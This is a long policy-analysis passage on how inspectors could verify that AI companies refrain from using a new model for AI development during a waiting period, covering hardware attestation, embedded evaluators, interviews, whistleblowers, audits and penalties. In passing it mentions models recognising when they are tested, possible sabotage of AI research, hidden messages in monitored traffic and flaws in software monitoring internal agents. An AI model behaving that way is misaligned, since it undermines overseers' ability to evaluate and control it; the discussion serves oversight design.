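The larger tests that show whether an idea will improve a company's best model are harder to hide than small experiments. Small experiments cannot always replace them. Gundlach and colleagues, cited by Scher, found that the benefit of several major innovations depends on the scale of training.

This need for large tests would help inspectors enforce a ban on AI research, because the tests themselves would be illegal. It would help less with a waiting period, during which people and older models may run the tests openly and the company has to hide only where the idea came from. A test could still lead an inspector to ask about the idea's source, but she could not determine it from a count of chip-hours.

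### When hardware evidence does bear on use

Where a model runs can strongly suggest what the company is using it for. Suppose a company reserves one cluster for training experiments and declares that its new model will run only on the clusters that serve customers. If attestation reports show the new model on the research cluster, the company has broken its declaration and probably the waiting period too. There might be an innocent explanation, such as moving some customer requests there because the other clusters were full, which the inspector could check against customers' bills. But finding the model only on customer clusters would not prove that the company complied, because a researcher can send it questions from anywhere.

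Network connections can be revealing for the same reason. An inspector who found that the new model's servers were sending data directly to the research cluster would have a specific transfer to investigate. She would need to check where data went rather than how much was sent, because a training script is tiny compared with a day's customer traffic. Cankaya also warns that a company can hide messages inside traffic that inspectors are monitoring.

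Accounting is most informative before a new model goes on sale. Until then there are no customers, so large amounts of inference must come from testing or other internal work. If the company has declared 200,000 chip-hours of safety tests and the model has used two million, the inspector knows that the other 1.8 million need another explanation. Once millions of customers are using the model, the inspector might not notice an extra 1.8 million chip-hours in the total.

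Physical measurements might eventually reveal purpose more directly. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that reconstructed users' text from signs of which parts of a model were active. An inspector who used such an attack would in effect be reading the prompts, which would raise the same confidentiality problems.

### Maturity and coverage

None of these techniques is ready for use in policing a large AI company. In 2025, Baker and colleagues concluded that companies or states could probably get around both chip features and external sensors until research made substantial progress. The 2026 experiments contribute to that progress, but they tested the current probes on one chip and the site-wide method only on simulated data. Kimpson and colleagues plan to test the site-wide method on many chips training together, but do not yet have the equipment.

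Re-running samples is closer to practical use. Karvonen and colleagues released a working tool and used it to spot-check companies that offer the open model Llama 3.1 8B. Attestation is already sold commercially, although its designers intended it to protect customers' data rather than to help inspectors.

IFP recommends that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and industry form a consortium to build prototypes and provide hardware on which researchers could test them. IFP also recommends prize competitions and government research programmes.

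Better equipment at known sites would still not detect computing elsewhere. A company could copy its new model to chips the inspector does not know about, and meters at its declared data centres would register nothing unusual. Governments might find a large secret data centre through satellite images or suppliers' records, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of about eight H100s in the world.

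## What people inside the lab and the pace of progress can show

Somebody has to set up a hidden cluster, and that person usually knows what it is for. Researchers using declared machines also usually know the purpose of their work. For example, a researcher might ask a new model to prove an inequality she needs for a training method, without mentioning training in her prompt. Meters don't record her purpose, but an inspector could learn it by working alongside her, interviewing her, having her sign a statement, or making it safe for her to report a breach.

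### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with access close to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei asked every leading AI company to admit such evaluators. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He considers them the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

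An evaluator who attends a research team's meetings and reads its chat can learn why the team started an experiment, who suggested it and which model they used. She may also hear about a project that is missing from the records the company gave her. Her usefulness depends on how much she is allowed to see, whether she can understand the research, and whether she is free to report what she finds.

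The nearest working precedent is in nuclear power. Scher notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time resident inspectors at every American nuclear plant since 1978. They work for the government, so the plant's operator cannot dismiss them, and the commission moves them to another site after at most seven years to keep them from growing too close to the staff.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in Amodei's September essay. By 15 October it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise in testing frontier models and should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

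EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six employees company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools. They may publish their conclusions without a veto from Anthropic, as Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive details. In its autumn assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material.

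That assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research began two months before the announcement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two, but a confidential version that METR read called a higher factor plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public would not have learned of the difference without an outsider's access.

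METR's access also had limits. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither requested nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. An inspector enforcing a cap on capabilities research would need that breakdown. During a waiting period, she would want it to see whether the budget for safety testing had grown suspiciously large.

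Evaluators can also test the systems that other inspectors would rely on. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the software that monitors its internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones affecting its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

### The White House Accord

Other companies have made vaguer promises. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence, released on 29 September 2026. Prokerala's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described several layers of oversight, from internal risk reviews to outside auditors and evaluators, whose reports each company's board would review.

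The Accord asks for outside assessment, but no law requires the companies to undergo it. The original text gave no dates, but in December the six companies agreed on a timetable with a government task force, as Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

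The timetable sets no deadline for the auditors. None of the dated commitments limits AI development, so an auditor could complete the agreed work without asking whether researchers were using a new model to build the next one.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what makes an assessor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire the firm that designed its safety controls to assess them, another could undergo a much stricter examination, and both would have kept the same promise. Desai's objection holds even though she runs a company that sells such assessments and would probably benefit from stricter standards.

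A September paper by 22 authors goes further and asks governments to consider auditors inside AI companies. The auditors would examine the work of some of the paper's own authors, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and a co-founder of Anthropic. Amodei also made embedded evaluators one of the five principles for legislation in his November essay. A legal right of access would make a large difference because a company could not withdraw it after an unwelcome finding.

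### Capture, secrecy and state access

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away, and is too close to the company. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally count as having a conflict of interest.

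METR's later work addresses part of this criticism. METR took no payment for the autumn assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. It publicly contradicted Anthropic about whether the company's models might have crossed an early-warning threshold, and it told readers how much evidence Anthropic had removed. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

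The objections about staffing and authority are harder to answer. The assessment used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives any evaluator in its position a reason to hold back criticism.

There is a better reason for secrecy than for dependence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to move faster. Inspectors would undermine a rule meant to slow AI development if they published new ways to speed it up. An evaluator checking a waiting period could avoid most of this problem. She could publish that a team had used the restricted model on the sixth day without describing the training method it was working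 on. The company could still dispute her finding, so a law could let a regulator see the full evidence even when the public could not.

However, the state could abuse full access. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, supposedly an independent division of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Amodei suggested that this center could decide when a pause is warranted. If its inspectors sat in research meetings at every leading company, an administration could learn a great deal about a company it disliked and might use a doubtful breach against it. Scher warns that governments could misuse verification for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A law could reduce the risk by limiting inspectors to questions of compliance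 and having them report to a body that the White House doesn't control.

### Interviews

People often remember where an idea came from even if they never wrote it down. An inspector could ask a researcher where her new scoring rule came from, then separately ask the colleague who reviewed her code. If one named the restricted model and the other a published paper, the inspector could ask to see the paper. The closest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit.

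METR's interviews at Anthropic provided explanations that the company's data could not provide. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the faster progress. Staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI. Interviews therefore seem better suited to finding out what happened on a particular project than to measuring a company-wide trend.

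Whom an inspector interviews matters a lot. Suppose that 1,000 people work in research and ten of them know about a breach. If she picked 15 people at random, about as many as METR interviewed, she would have a 14% chance of including at least one of the ten, and she would need to interview about 260 for a 95% chance. She could do much better by starting with the people who manage the computing cluster, or with a team whose records looked odd.

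Employees must also feel able to answer truthfully. An inspector would learn more if no manager was in the room and lying to her was a crime, as lying to federal investigators is in the United States. Scher considers lie detectors a possible addition, but notes that scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. An odd reading might therefore justify little more than another question.

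### Signed attestations

A company could also have several employees sign a statement that it had obeyed the rule. Scher suggests at least five, from different divisions. The idea is based on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, under which the chief executives and chief financial officers of American public companies personally certify financial reports each quarter and face criminal penalties for false statements.

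An attestation contains no evidence beyond what its signatories know. Its main value is that they can no longer stay silent about a breach. A manager who might have ignored a colleague's use of a restricted model has to stop it, lie, or refuse to sign, and a refusal would show an inspector where to look.

Who signs the statement matters more than how many people sign it. Five people in sales, finance and customer support could truthfully declare that they knew of no breach even if one had occurred. For a waiting period, better signatories would be the people responsible for pretraining, reinforcement learning, the research cluster and access to the new model. They should name the model and the dates, and state whether anyone used the model's output in training software or data. A general assurance of compliance would leave room for disagreement about what counts as AI development.

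Quarterly attestations, as under Sarbanes-Oxley, would be too slow. If a company ended its model's waiting period after 14 days, the signatories could sign on day 15, before researchers gained access. Scher calls attestations cheap to implement but ineffective against a highly competent adversary, because a company prepared to run a secret project can also find people willing to sign.

### Whistleblowers

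A whistleblower can reveal a breach that the inspector had no reason to suspect, including one on computers she did not know existed. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective of his methods for finding covert projects.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs the programme that serves as the model for rewarding whistleblowers. It pays people who report financial misconduct 10% to 30% of the money collected as a result, protects them from retaliation and lets them report anonymously. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But the reward depends on the size of the penalty. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so the same percentages would yield at most $300,000 for one violation, possibly much less than a senior researcher would lose in shares and future pay.

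SB 53 offers no such reward, but it prohibits AI developers from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A capabilities researcher, who would be more likely to see a forbidden use of a new model, might not qualify. Breaching a voluntary waiting period also would not normally count as a violation of the law. A law that created a waiting period could protect everyone in the company who reported a breach, including contractors.

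Employees would also need to understand the rule. An engineer who speeds up chip code for customers may disagree in good faith with a colleague about whether she is complying. Scher recommends teaching researchers what the restrictions forbid and how to report a violation. An advice line that answered questions about unclear cases within a day would prevent some mistaken accusations and accidental breaches.

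A large conspiracy is more likely to leak than a small one. If 100 people knew about a breach and each independently had a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87%. With only five people, it would be 10%. These figures are only illustrative, because real colleagues influence each other. Automation is a problem because a few people with many agents could eventually do work that would once have needed a department of potential witnesses.

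### Looking for a slowdown

If nobody at the company talks, an inspector can still look at its results. A company that stopped using its new model for AI development will probably improve its models more slowly than one that carried on. Its researchers will probably also get less done per person, and people or older models will probably do a larger share of the work.

Some of the data for such a comparison already exist. IFP's first recommendation is for companies and industry bodies to publish information on trends in automated AI research. It divides the abilities needed for this research into software engineering and "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth trying. METR compared Anthropic's benchmark scores with its training compute, headcount and use of AI. Tests of a model's research ability help to estimate how large a slowdown to expect, because they show what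 the company could do with the model. Data on the company's actual work are needed to check whether the slowdown happened.

| Measure | If the company obeys the rule | What else could affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in benchmark scores | Slower in later models | A better human idea, more computing power, or tests that have become too easy |
| Experiments per researcher | About the same as before the new model arrived | Hiring, deadlines, or a shortage of free chips |
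| Share of tasks that AI leads | About the same as before | A different mix of tasks |
| Researchers' own estimates of their speed | No sudden rise | Enthusiasm, or better software around an old model |

Staff's reports of how much AI speeds up their work can differ widely from estimates of how much faster models are improving. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said that the most capable internal model made them, on average, about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR, which regarded the polls as very loose evidence, estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Faster work may not speed up progress by the same amount, because setting up an experiment more quickly does not shorten the training run that follows, and the experiment may still fail.

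A short waiting period would produce only a tiny slowdown. If research goes 10% faster with the new model than with the previous one, a company that cheated throughout a 14-day wait would gain the equivalent of 1.4 days of research over one that complied, or nine days if the wait were 90 days. Even with months of data and Anthropic's cooperation, METR could not rule out a pace about a fifth below its central estimate or nearly half above it. No benchmark comparison of this kind could detect a gain of 1.4 days.

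A standing ban on all help from AI would be easier to detect. If it removed the roughly 80% of Anthropic's acceleration that METR tentatively attributed to AI, the pace would fall from 1.9 to about 1.2 times the historical rate, outside METR's main confidence interval. But other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates as low as 1.1, so an inspector still could not be sure which of the two paces she was observing.

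### Other causes and uncertain baselines

Progress also depends on how many researchers a company has, how many chips it uses and how good its ideas are. An inspector can check some of these. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, before AI became the main cause.

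The baseline is uncertain too. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic was unusually slow then, its later acceleration would look larger than it was. METR's estimate was lower when it included other companies' models, which it said might be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. A company expecting a waiting period might even benefit from overstating its past rate of progress, so that a later gain looked ordinary.

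IFP also raises the possibility that even fully automated research would only keep AI improving at its current rate, because new ideas might be harder to find or data might run short. The forbidden use of a new model could then prevent a slowdown without producing any acceleration for an inspector to detect.

Results also arrive late, usually well after a 14-day wait has ended. Tests of unreleased models would shorten the delay. METR dated unreleased models by when they became available to most of Anthropic's employees. That date is much more informative than a public launch date, but it still comes after training. Daily counts of experiments and code changes could show something unusual during the wait itself, but they would also produce more false alarms.

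### From an unexplained gain to an inquiry

In his catalogue, Scher ranks checking for unexplained capability gains eleventh of the twelve methods for monitoring declared companies. He has in mind an agreement that restricts both computing power and research, so AI should barely improve and almost any gain would be suspicious. Under a waiting period, companies may still use people and older models to improve their models, so a gain is much weaker evidence of a violation. Scher adds that some models can recognise when they are being tested, and that researchers cannot reliably predict how much a given amount of work will improve a model. He concludes that test results can only show that further investigation is needed.

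Changes in the pace of research could help an inspector decide what to investigate. Suppose a research division runs 400 experiments a week with the help of an older model. In the first week of the waiting period for a new model, it runs 600, although staff numbers and recorded use of the older model have not changed. The inspector would have good reason to ask who planned the additional 200 and to interview those people before their memories faded. They might have been clearing a backlog, in which case the plans should predate the new model. If nobody could explain where the plans came from, she could examine that division's records first.

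A regulator could write such triggers into the rule in advance and require the company to explain any result that exceeded them. It could check a claim about hiring against the payroll and a claim about computing power against chip records. Any gain that remained unexplained would justify a search but not a penalty, because the company's researchers might simply have had a good idea.

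## The argument that such a rule cannot be verified

A sceptic could accept that usage records, chip measurements, interviews and research results all tell an inspector something, and still conclude that an end-use restriction on AI development is pointless. The argument has four premises:

1. Forbidden and permitted uses of a model leave the same traces.
2. The company controls most of those traces.
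3. Even a small amount of forbidden use matters.
4. A rule is worth having only if inspectors would probably find breaches of it.

The first two premises imply that an inspector would often miss a breach, especially a small one. If the third is true, she must catch even small breaches, and if the fourth is also true, her likely failure to do so is a reason not to have the rule.

### How far the premises hold

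The first premise is largely true of hardware, because a chip draws the same power for a permitted question as for a forbidden one. But it is false of most text, since a researcher who asks a model to rewrite her training script usually reveals what she is doing. The AI Futures Project thinks that auditors could learn, with some practice, to judge from a model's activity whether it is helping with AI development. Larsen and Dean argue that the exact boundary matters little as long as work on the permitted side cannot produce large gains in capability. That test could be used to classify whole projects, but it would not establish the purpose of a single mathematics question.

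The first premise therefore depends on whether inspectors can read the prompts. A government can let its own inspectors read them, but would rarely let a rival state's inspectors do so, because the prompts contain the research that each side most wants to protect. The premise is thus mostly true between rivals.

Companies do control most of the evidence. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission about Anthropic's published model reports, which run to hundreds of pages: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The second premise holds in both settings, but its consequences differ because a government can compel its own companies to keep and produce records, whereas a foreign inspector depends on a state that may be helping the company to cheat.

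The third premise is weaker than it looks, at least for now. If the new model speeds up research by 10%, as assumed earlier, a company that cheated throughout a 14-day wait would gain 1.4 days of research, and one that used the model for only a tenth of its research would gain about three and a half hours. The premise would become true if new models were far better than old ones at having ideas, because a single session might then be worth months of routine coding. OpenAI's account of how its coding agent helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that this could happen.

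Even a very good idea is most valuable in a large training run, and large computing clusters are the hardest to hide. Scher therefore suggests reviewing the code of training runs on monitored clusters for new methods. Under a waiting period, a new method may be lawful, so the inspector would have to ask for the notes and experiments that led to it. Rival states have even less reason to worry about a few isolated sessions, because they fear a sustained secret programme, which would involve far more use.

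The fourth premise is mostly false within one country. Police catch few speeding drivers, but speed limits still slow traffic. Scher guesses that criminalising frontier AI research would cut the effort devoted to it to 1–10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement. A 14-day delay without criminal penalties would presumably change behaviour less. Scher also describes established developers such as OpenAI as generally law-abiding. However, a rule that only honest companies obeyed would give dishonest companies an advantage, so a government would need some chance of catching cheats.

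The fourth premise is close to true between rival states. A government is unlikely to hold back its own companies for years if it cannot tell whether the other side is doing the same.

### Keeping the new model off research systems

A government could avoid much of the difficulty of verifying purpose by requiring structural separation, under which a company keeps its new model off its research systems until the waiting period ends. An inspector would not have to establish why a capabilities researcher used the model, because any such use would be a breach. annawang's rule, which allows only safety testing during the wait, comes close to this. According to elifland and romeo, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger has also argued for blocking internal deployment rather than moving computing power away from capabilities research.

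A 60-day wait might work as follows:

1. Before training ends, the company gives the inspector a list of the machines that will run the model and the accounts that may use it. None of the accounts belongs to a capabilities researcher or to an agent working for one.
2. When training ends, the company files the model's fingerprint with the inspector, which starts the clock. It moves the model to the listed machines and deletes it from the training cluster.
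3. The research systems run only models on an approved list, which includes older models but not the new one.
4. The inspector arrives unannounced, compares the models on the research systems with the approved list, and examines the network connections. She also sits at a researcher's desk and tries to reach the new model.
5. On day 60, the company adds the new model to the approved list.

The transfer in the second step is necessary because every model starts on a research system. Separation cannot start earlier, since reinforcement learning requires the unfinished model to run on the training cluster. annawang's rule also allows this. It would also penalise a developer that wrongly claimed a model was too weak for the rule to cover.

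The approved list is the least mature part. Scher discusses chips that would run only approved models, but notes that chips cannot easily prove which model they are running while AI companies' software and hardware remain proprietary. The closest precedent is copy protection for films and software, which has a poor record. The AI Futures Project is more optimistic about domestic rules. It thinks embedded auditors and government enforcement should be enough. Signed software reports would add protection, because a company would probably have to tamper physically with its own data centres to defeat them.

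Separation makes the inspector's question easier to answer, but she still has to know that she has seen everything. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, writes that to verify a delay in internal deployment, auditors must establish that no internal job runs the restricted model, be able to tell internal jobs from customers' jobs, and account for all the company's computing power. Separation therefore answers the sceptic's first premise but not the second. Larsen and Dean believe that strong auditing could limit the error in a company's reported use of computing power to about 6%, even if the company had good reason to cheat.

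Another difficulty arises if the company sells the new model during the wait, because its researchers might use it from outside the company. Lifland would therefore have auditors check that nobody uses the version on sale for AI development and brings the results back into the company. They would also check whether the company is using other companies' models in this way. The auditors would again have to judge what a customer's session was for.

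A stricter rule could postpone sales until the wait ended. Any copy outside the test machines would then be suspicious, but the public would lose the early access that makes an end-use restriction more attractive than a ban on the model. A company might accept a 14-day delay, but a 90-day delay could take up much of the time in which its model was the best on the market.

Separation has an extra advantage between rival states, because a list of machines and a model's fingerprint reveal much less than the company's prompts. But it would work only at sites that each state had declared, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest challenge for any international agreement.

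### The cost to safety research

The strictest form of separation would also bar safety researchers from using the new model. Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every three months. With a 14-day wait, its safety researchers could not use the newest model for about 15% of the year. With a 60-day wait, the share would be 66%. With a 90-day wait, it would be 99%, so they would almost always be working one generation behind.

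Some research would lose little without the new model, because the previous one is nearly as good an assistant. But nobody can learn from an old model whether a new one deceives its supervisors. annawang expects that as models improve, some problems will become harder to find quickly, such as those that appear only in large groups of agents, on long tasks or when a model has a memory. A ban on testing the new model would waste the time that the wait is meant to provide.

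A workable rule therefore needs exceptions, and each one makes the inspector ask about purpose again:

| Exception | What the inspector would have to decide |
|---|---|
| Safety testing | Did the company want to find dangers, or to learn which training recipe worked best? |
| Alignment research | Will the new method make later models safer, more capable, or both? |
| Security repairs | Does the repaired software also run training experiments? |
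| Customer service | Is the account serving customers or the research division? |
| Emergencies | Is the incident real, and did the special use stop when it ended? |

The hardest case may be a test of whether the new model would sabotage AI research. Testers would have to give it realistic research to do, with a copy of the company's training code and some experiments to run. The inspector would see a restricted model doing AI development. If the model behaved well, it might produce a useful improvement.

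The AI Futures Project's proposal to reserve computing power for published safety research includes a way to make such judgements less important. The government would start with a share small enough, such as 5%, that it would not mind much if companies spent all of it on capabilities. The share would grow only if the arrangement seemed to produce safety research without too much progress in capabilities. The government could also forbid companies to do safety research with the rest of their computing power, so that they could not use safety as an excuse for what they do with it.

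Applied to a waiting period, this would mean giving the safety team a fixed, fairly small allowance of time on the new model. The team would publish its work and keep its results out of training until the wait ended. An inspector could measure the time used without reading every session. A smaller allowance would reduce what a company could gain by abusing it, but also how much safety research the team could do. For a 14-day wait, it is probably best to exempt only testing, because other safety research can wait two weeks.

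### Making the company justify each use

A law could instead require the company to show that each internal use of the new model was permitted, and treat any use the company could not explain as a breach. The inspector would then no longer lose every ambiguous case. The chemical weapons treaty and US export controls have similar rules. Under the treaty, the holder of a toxic chemical needs a permitted purpose, and under the export controls, a buyer who refuses an end-use check can lose access to American goods.

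Scher's proposal that companies register research plans in advance is the nearest equivalent for AI. He thinks that automation could make the reviews much faster than those for drug trials. A company would then need a record linking each use of the model to a registered plan. Larsen and Dean have designed a suitable log for their cap on capabilities research. For each internal job, it would record:

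- who ran the job, when, and on which model
- the type of chip and the number of chip-hours
- the transcript, unless the user had an agreement that the company would not keep one
- whether the output went into training
- any AI research jobs that the model launched

The last two entries would be particularly useful during a waiting period, because they would show where the model's output went. If the output of a "customer service" job had gone into a training run, the company would have to explain why.

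Larsen and Dean would also have each company publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects outside capabilities research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. The reports could appear every two weeks, which matches Anthropic's 14 days. A project using 0.1% of the computing power in that group would have about a 3% chance of being chosen. An inspector looking for small breaches would do better to sample only the projects that used the restricted model.

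Reversing the burden of proof works well against missing records. A company could no longer excuse an unlogged block of computing time by saying that nobody had proved a breach. The reversal works less well against false explanations, because a company that plans a breach can also prepare an innocent description of it. A company also cannot prove that the uses it has explained are the only ones.

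The main burden would fall on honest staff. An engineer who used the model lawfully but kept poor notes would put her employer in breach, and many colleagues might avoid the model to be safe. Registering whole projects would be more practical than justifying every session, since a large company may have a million sessions a day. The penalties would also have to reflect the uncertainty. American prosecutors must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, so a missing explanation should not be enough to send anyone to prison, though it could reasonably justify a fine or a longer wait for that model.

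Within one country, this reply is fairly strong because a regulator can demand an explanation and punish a refusal. A rival state may have honest reasons for refusing to explain its research, such as military secrecy, so its refusal is weaker evidence of a violation. A verifier also could not request an explanation from a secret site it did not know about.

### Serving internal models to competitors

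Another proposal would leave AI development lawful but reduce the profit from doing it with a private model. Once a company gave a new model to its own researchers, it would also have to serve that model to researchers at other AI companies. A model that was unusually good at research would then help its developer's competitors as well, so companies would have less reason to race to build one.

An inspector would have far less to verify. She would only have to confirm that the model widely used inside the company was the one that outsiders could use, without knowing what anyone used it for or monitoring researchers and data centres. Competitors would do much of the checking for her, since they have the skill to notice a weakened version and a strong reason to complain. A domestic law covering only American companies could achieve much of the effect.

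However, the inspector would still have to find out whether a small team had a better model that the company had not shared. This is the completeness problem again, and the incentive to hide such a model would be strong. The company might also charge competitors so much that few could afford the shared model, so the law would have to regulate prices as well as access.

Unlike a waiting period, the proposal could speed up AI development as a whole, at least at first, by helping weaker companies catch up. It would also spread models with dangerous hacking abilities more widely, although it would let outside safety teams test them. A government could combine the two rules by barring everyone from using a new model for AI development during the waiting period, then opening it to all companies on the same day. A company that violated the waiting period would gain only a short head start.

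If the United States and China agreed to such a rule, each would have to let the other's companies use its best models, which American export policy is largely meant to prevent. Neither country could be sure that the other had shared its best models.

### Penalties and later audits

A government could also accept that it would miss many breaches as they happened, and rely on penalties, insiders and later audits to deter them. The AI Futures Project suggests that harsh penalties, along with interviews and whistleblower protections, might be enough to verify how companies divide their computing power, although it would prefer to have auditors as well.

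An illustrative example shows how much depends on time. Suppose that an inspector visits once every 30 days, and that each visit has a 10% chance of finding a breach, whatever the earlier visits found. The chance that *n* visits all miss it is 0.9 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of finding it is:

*1 − 0.9ⁿ*

That is 10% after one visit, 19% after two, 27% after three and 72% after twelve. If the inspector can find the breach only while the wait is still running, a short wait gives her very few chances:

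| Waiting period | Visits during the wait | Chance of finding the breach during the wait | Chance after 12 visits, if the evidence survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | None or one | About 5% on average | 72% |
| 60 days | Two | 19% | 72% |
| 90 days | Three | 27% | 72% |

The figure for 14 days is so low because a wait that starts at a random time has less than a 50% chance of including a visit. Once the wait ends, researchers may lawfully use the model, so an inspector who looks only at current work will find nothing wrong. If records are preserved, she can still identify a session from day six as a breach, however late she reads them. In this example, keeping records for a year makes the 14-day rule as enforceable as the 90-day one.

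The 72% figure assumes that each visit has an independent chance of finding a breach, which is too optimistic if every visit repeats the same search of the same files. If half of all breaches never enter the records, and each visit has a 20% chance of finding one of the others, the first visit still has a 10% chance of success, but twelve visits have only a 47% chance, and no number of visits could raise it above 50%. An inspector would therefore gain more by varying her methods, for instance by interviewing the team one month and examining training code the next, than by repeating one search.

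Later audits can use the records that researchers keep. Scher points out that research is difficult and that researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments, which often leaves a paper trail. A law could require companies to keep these records for several years and forbid staff to use a restricted model under agreements that leave no transcript.

The chance of discovery also determines how large a penalty must be to deter a violation. For a company that cares only about money, the fine must exceed the gain from the violation divided by the chance of having to pay. A fine of about 1.4 times the gain would be enough if that chance were 72%, but it would have to be more than 20 times the gain if the chance were 5%. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation might be trivial compared with the value of a lead over competitors, even if discovery were certain.

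Personal liability could be more effective. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish their computing figures through a channel that carries penalties for false reports, starting with their safety frameworks under SB 53 and later moving to financial disclosures or a dedicated law. They expect directors and chief executives would then check their own companies carefully to be sure they were not lying. This could uncover a breach that senior managers did not know about, but not one they had ordered.

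If a company breaks a single short wait, discovering the breach late does little harm, because the company has gained perhaps a day or two of research. A company that cheats on every new model gains more but risks being caught each time. If it broke six consecutive 60-day waits and the inspector visited twice during each, the inspector would have a 72% chance of finding at least one breach, even if no evidence remained after each wait ended. Deterrence is least reliable when a company believes that a few months' lead will be decisive, because it may not expect a fine next year to matter.

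The problem is worse between rival states, because no court can fine the violator. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted AI development. If American companies stopped under an agreement that China secretly ignored, and inspectors did not discover the breach until their twelfth monthly inspection, the United States might already have lost its lead.
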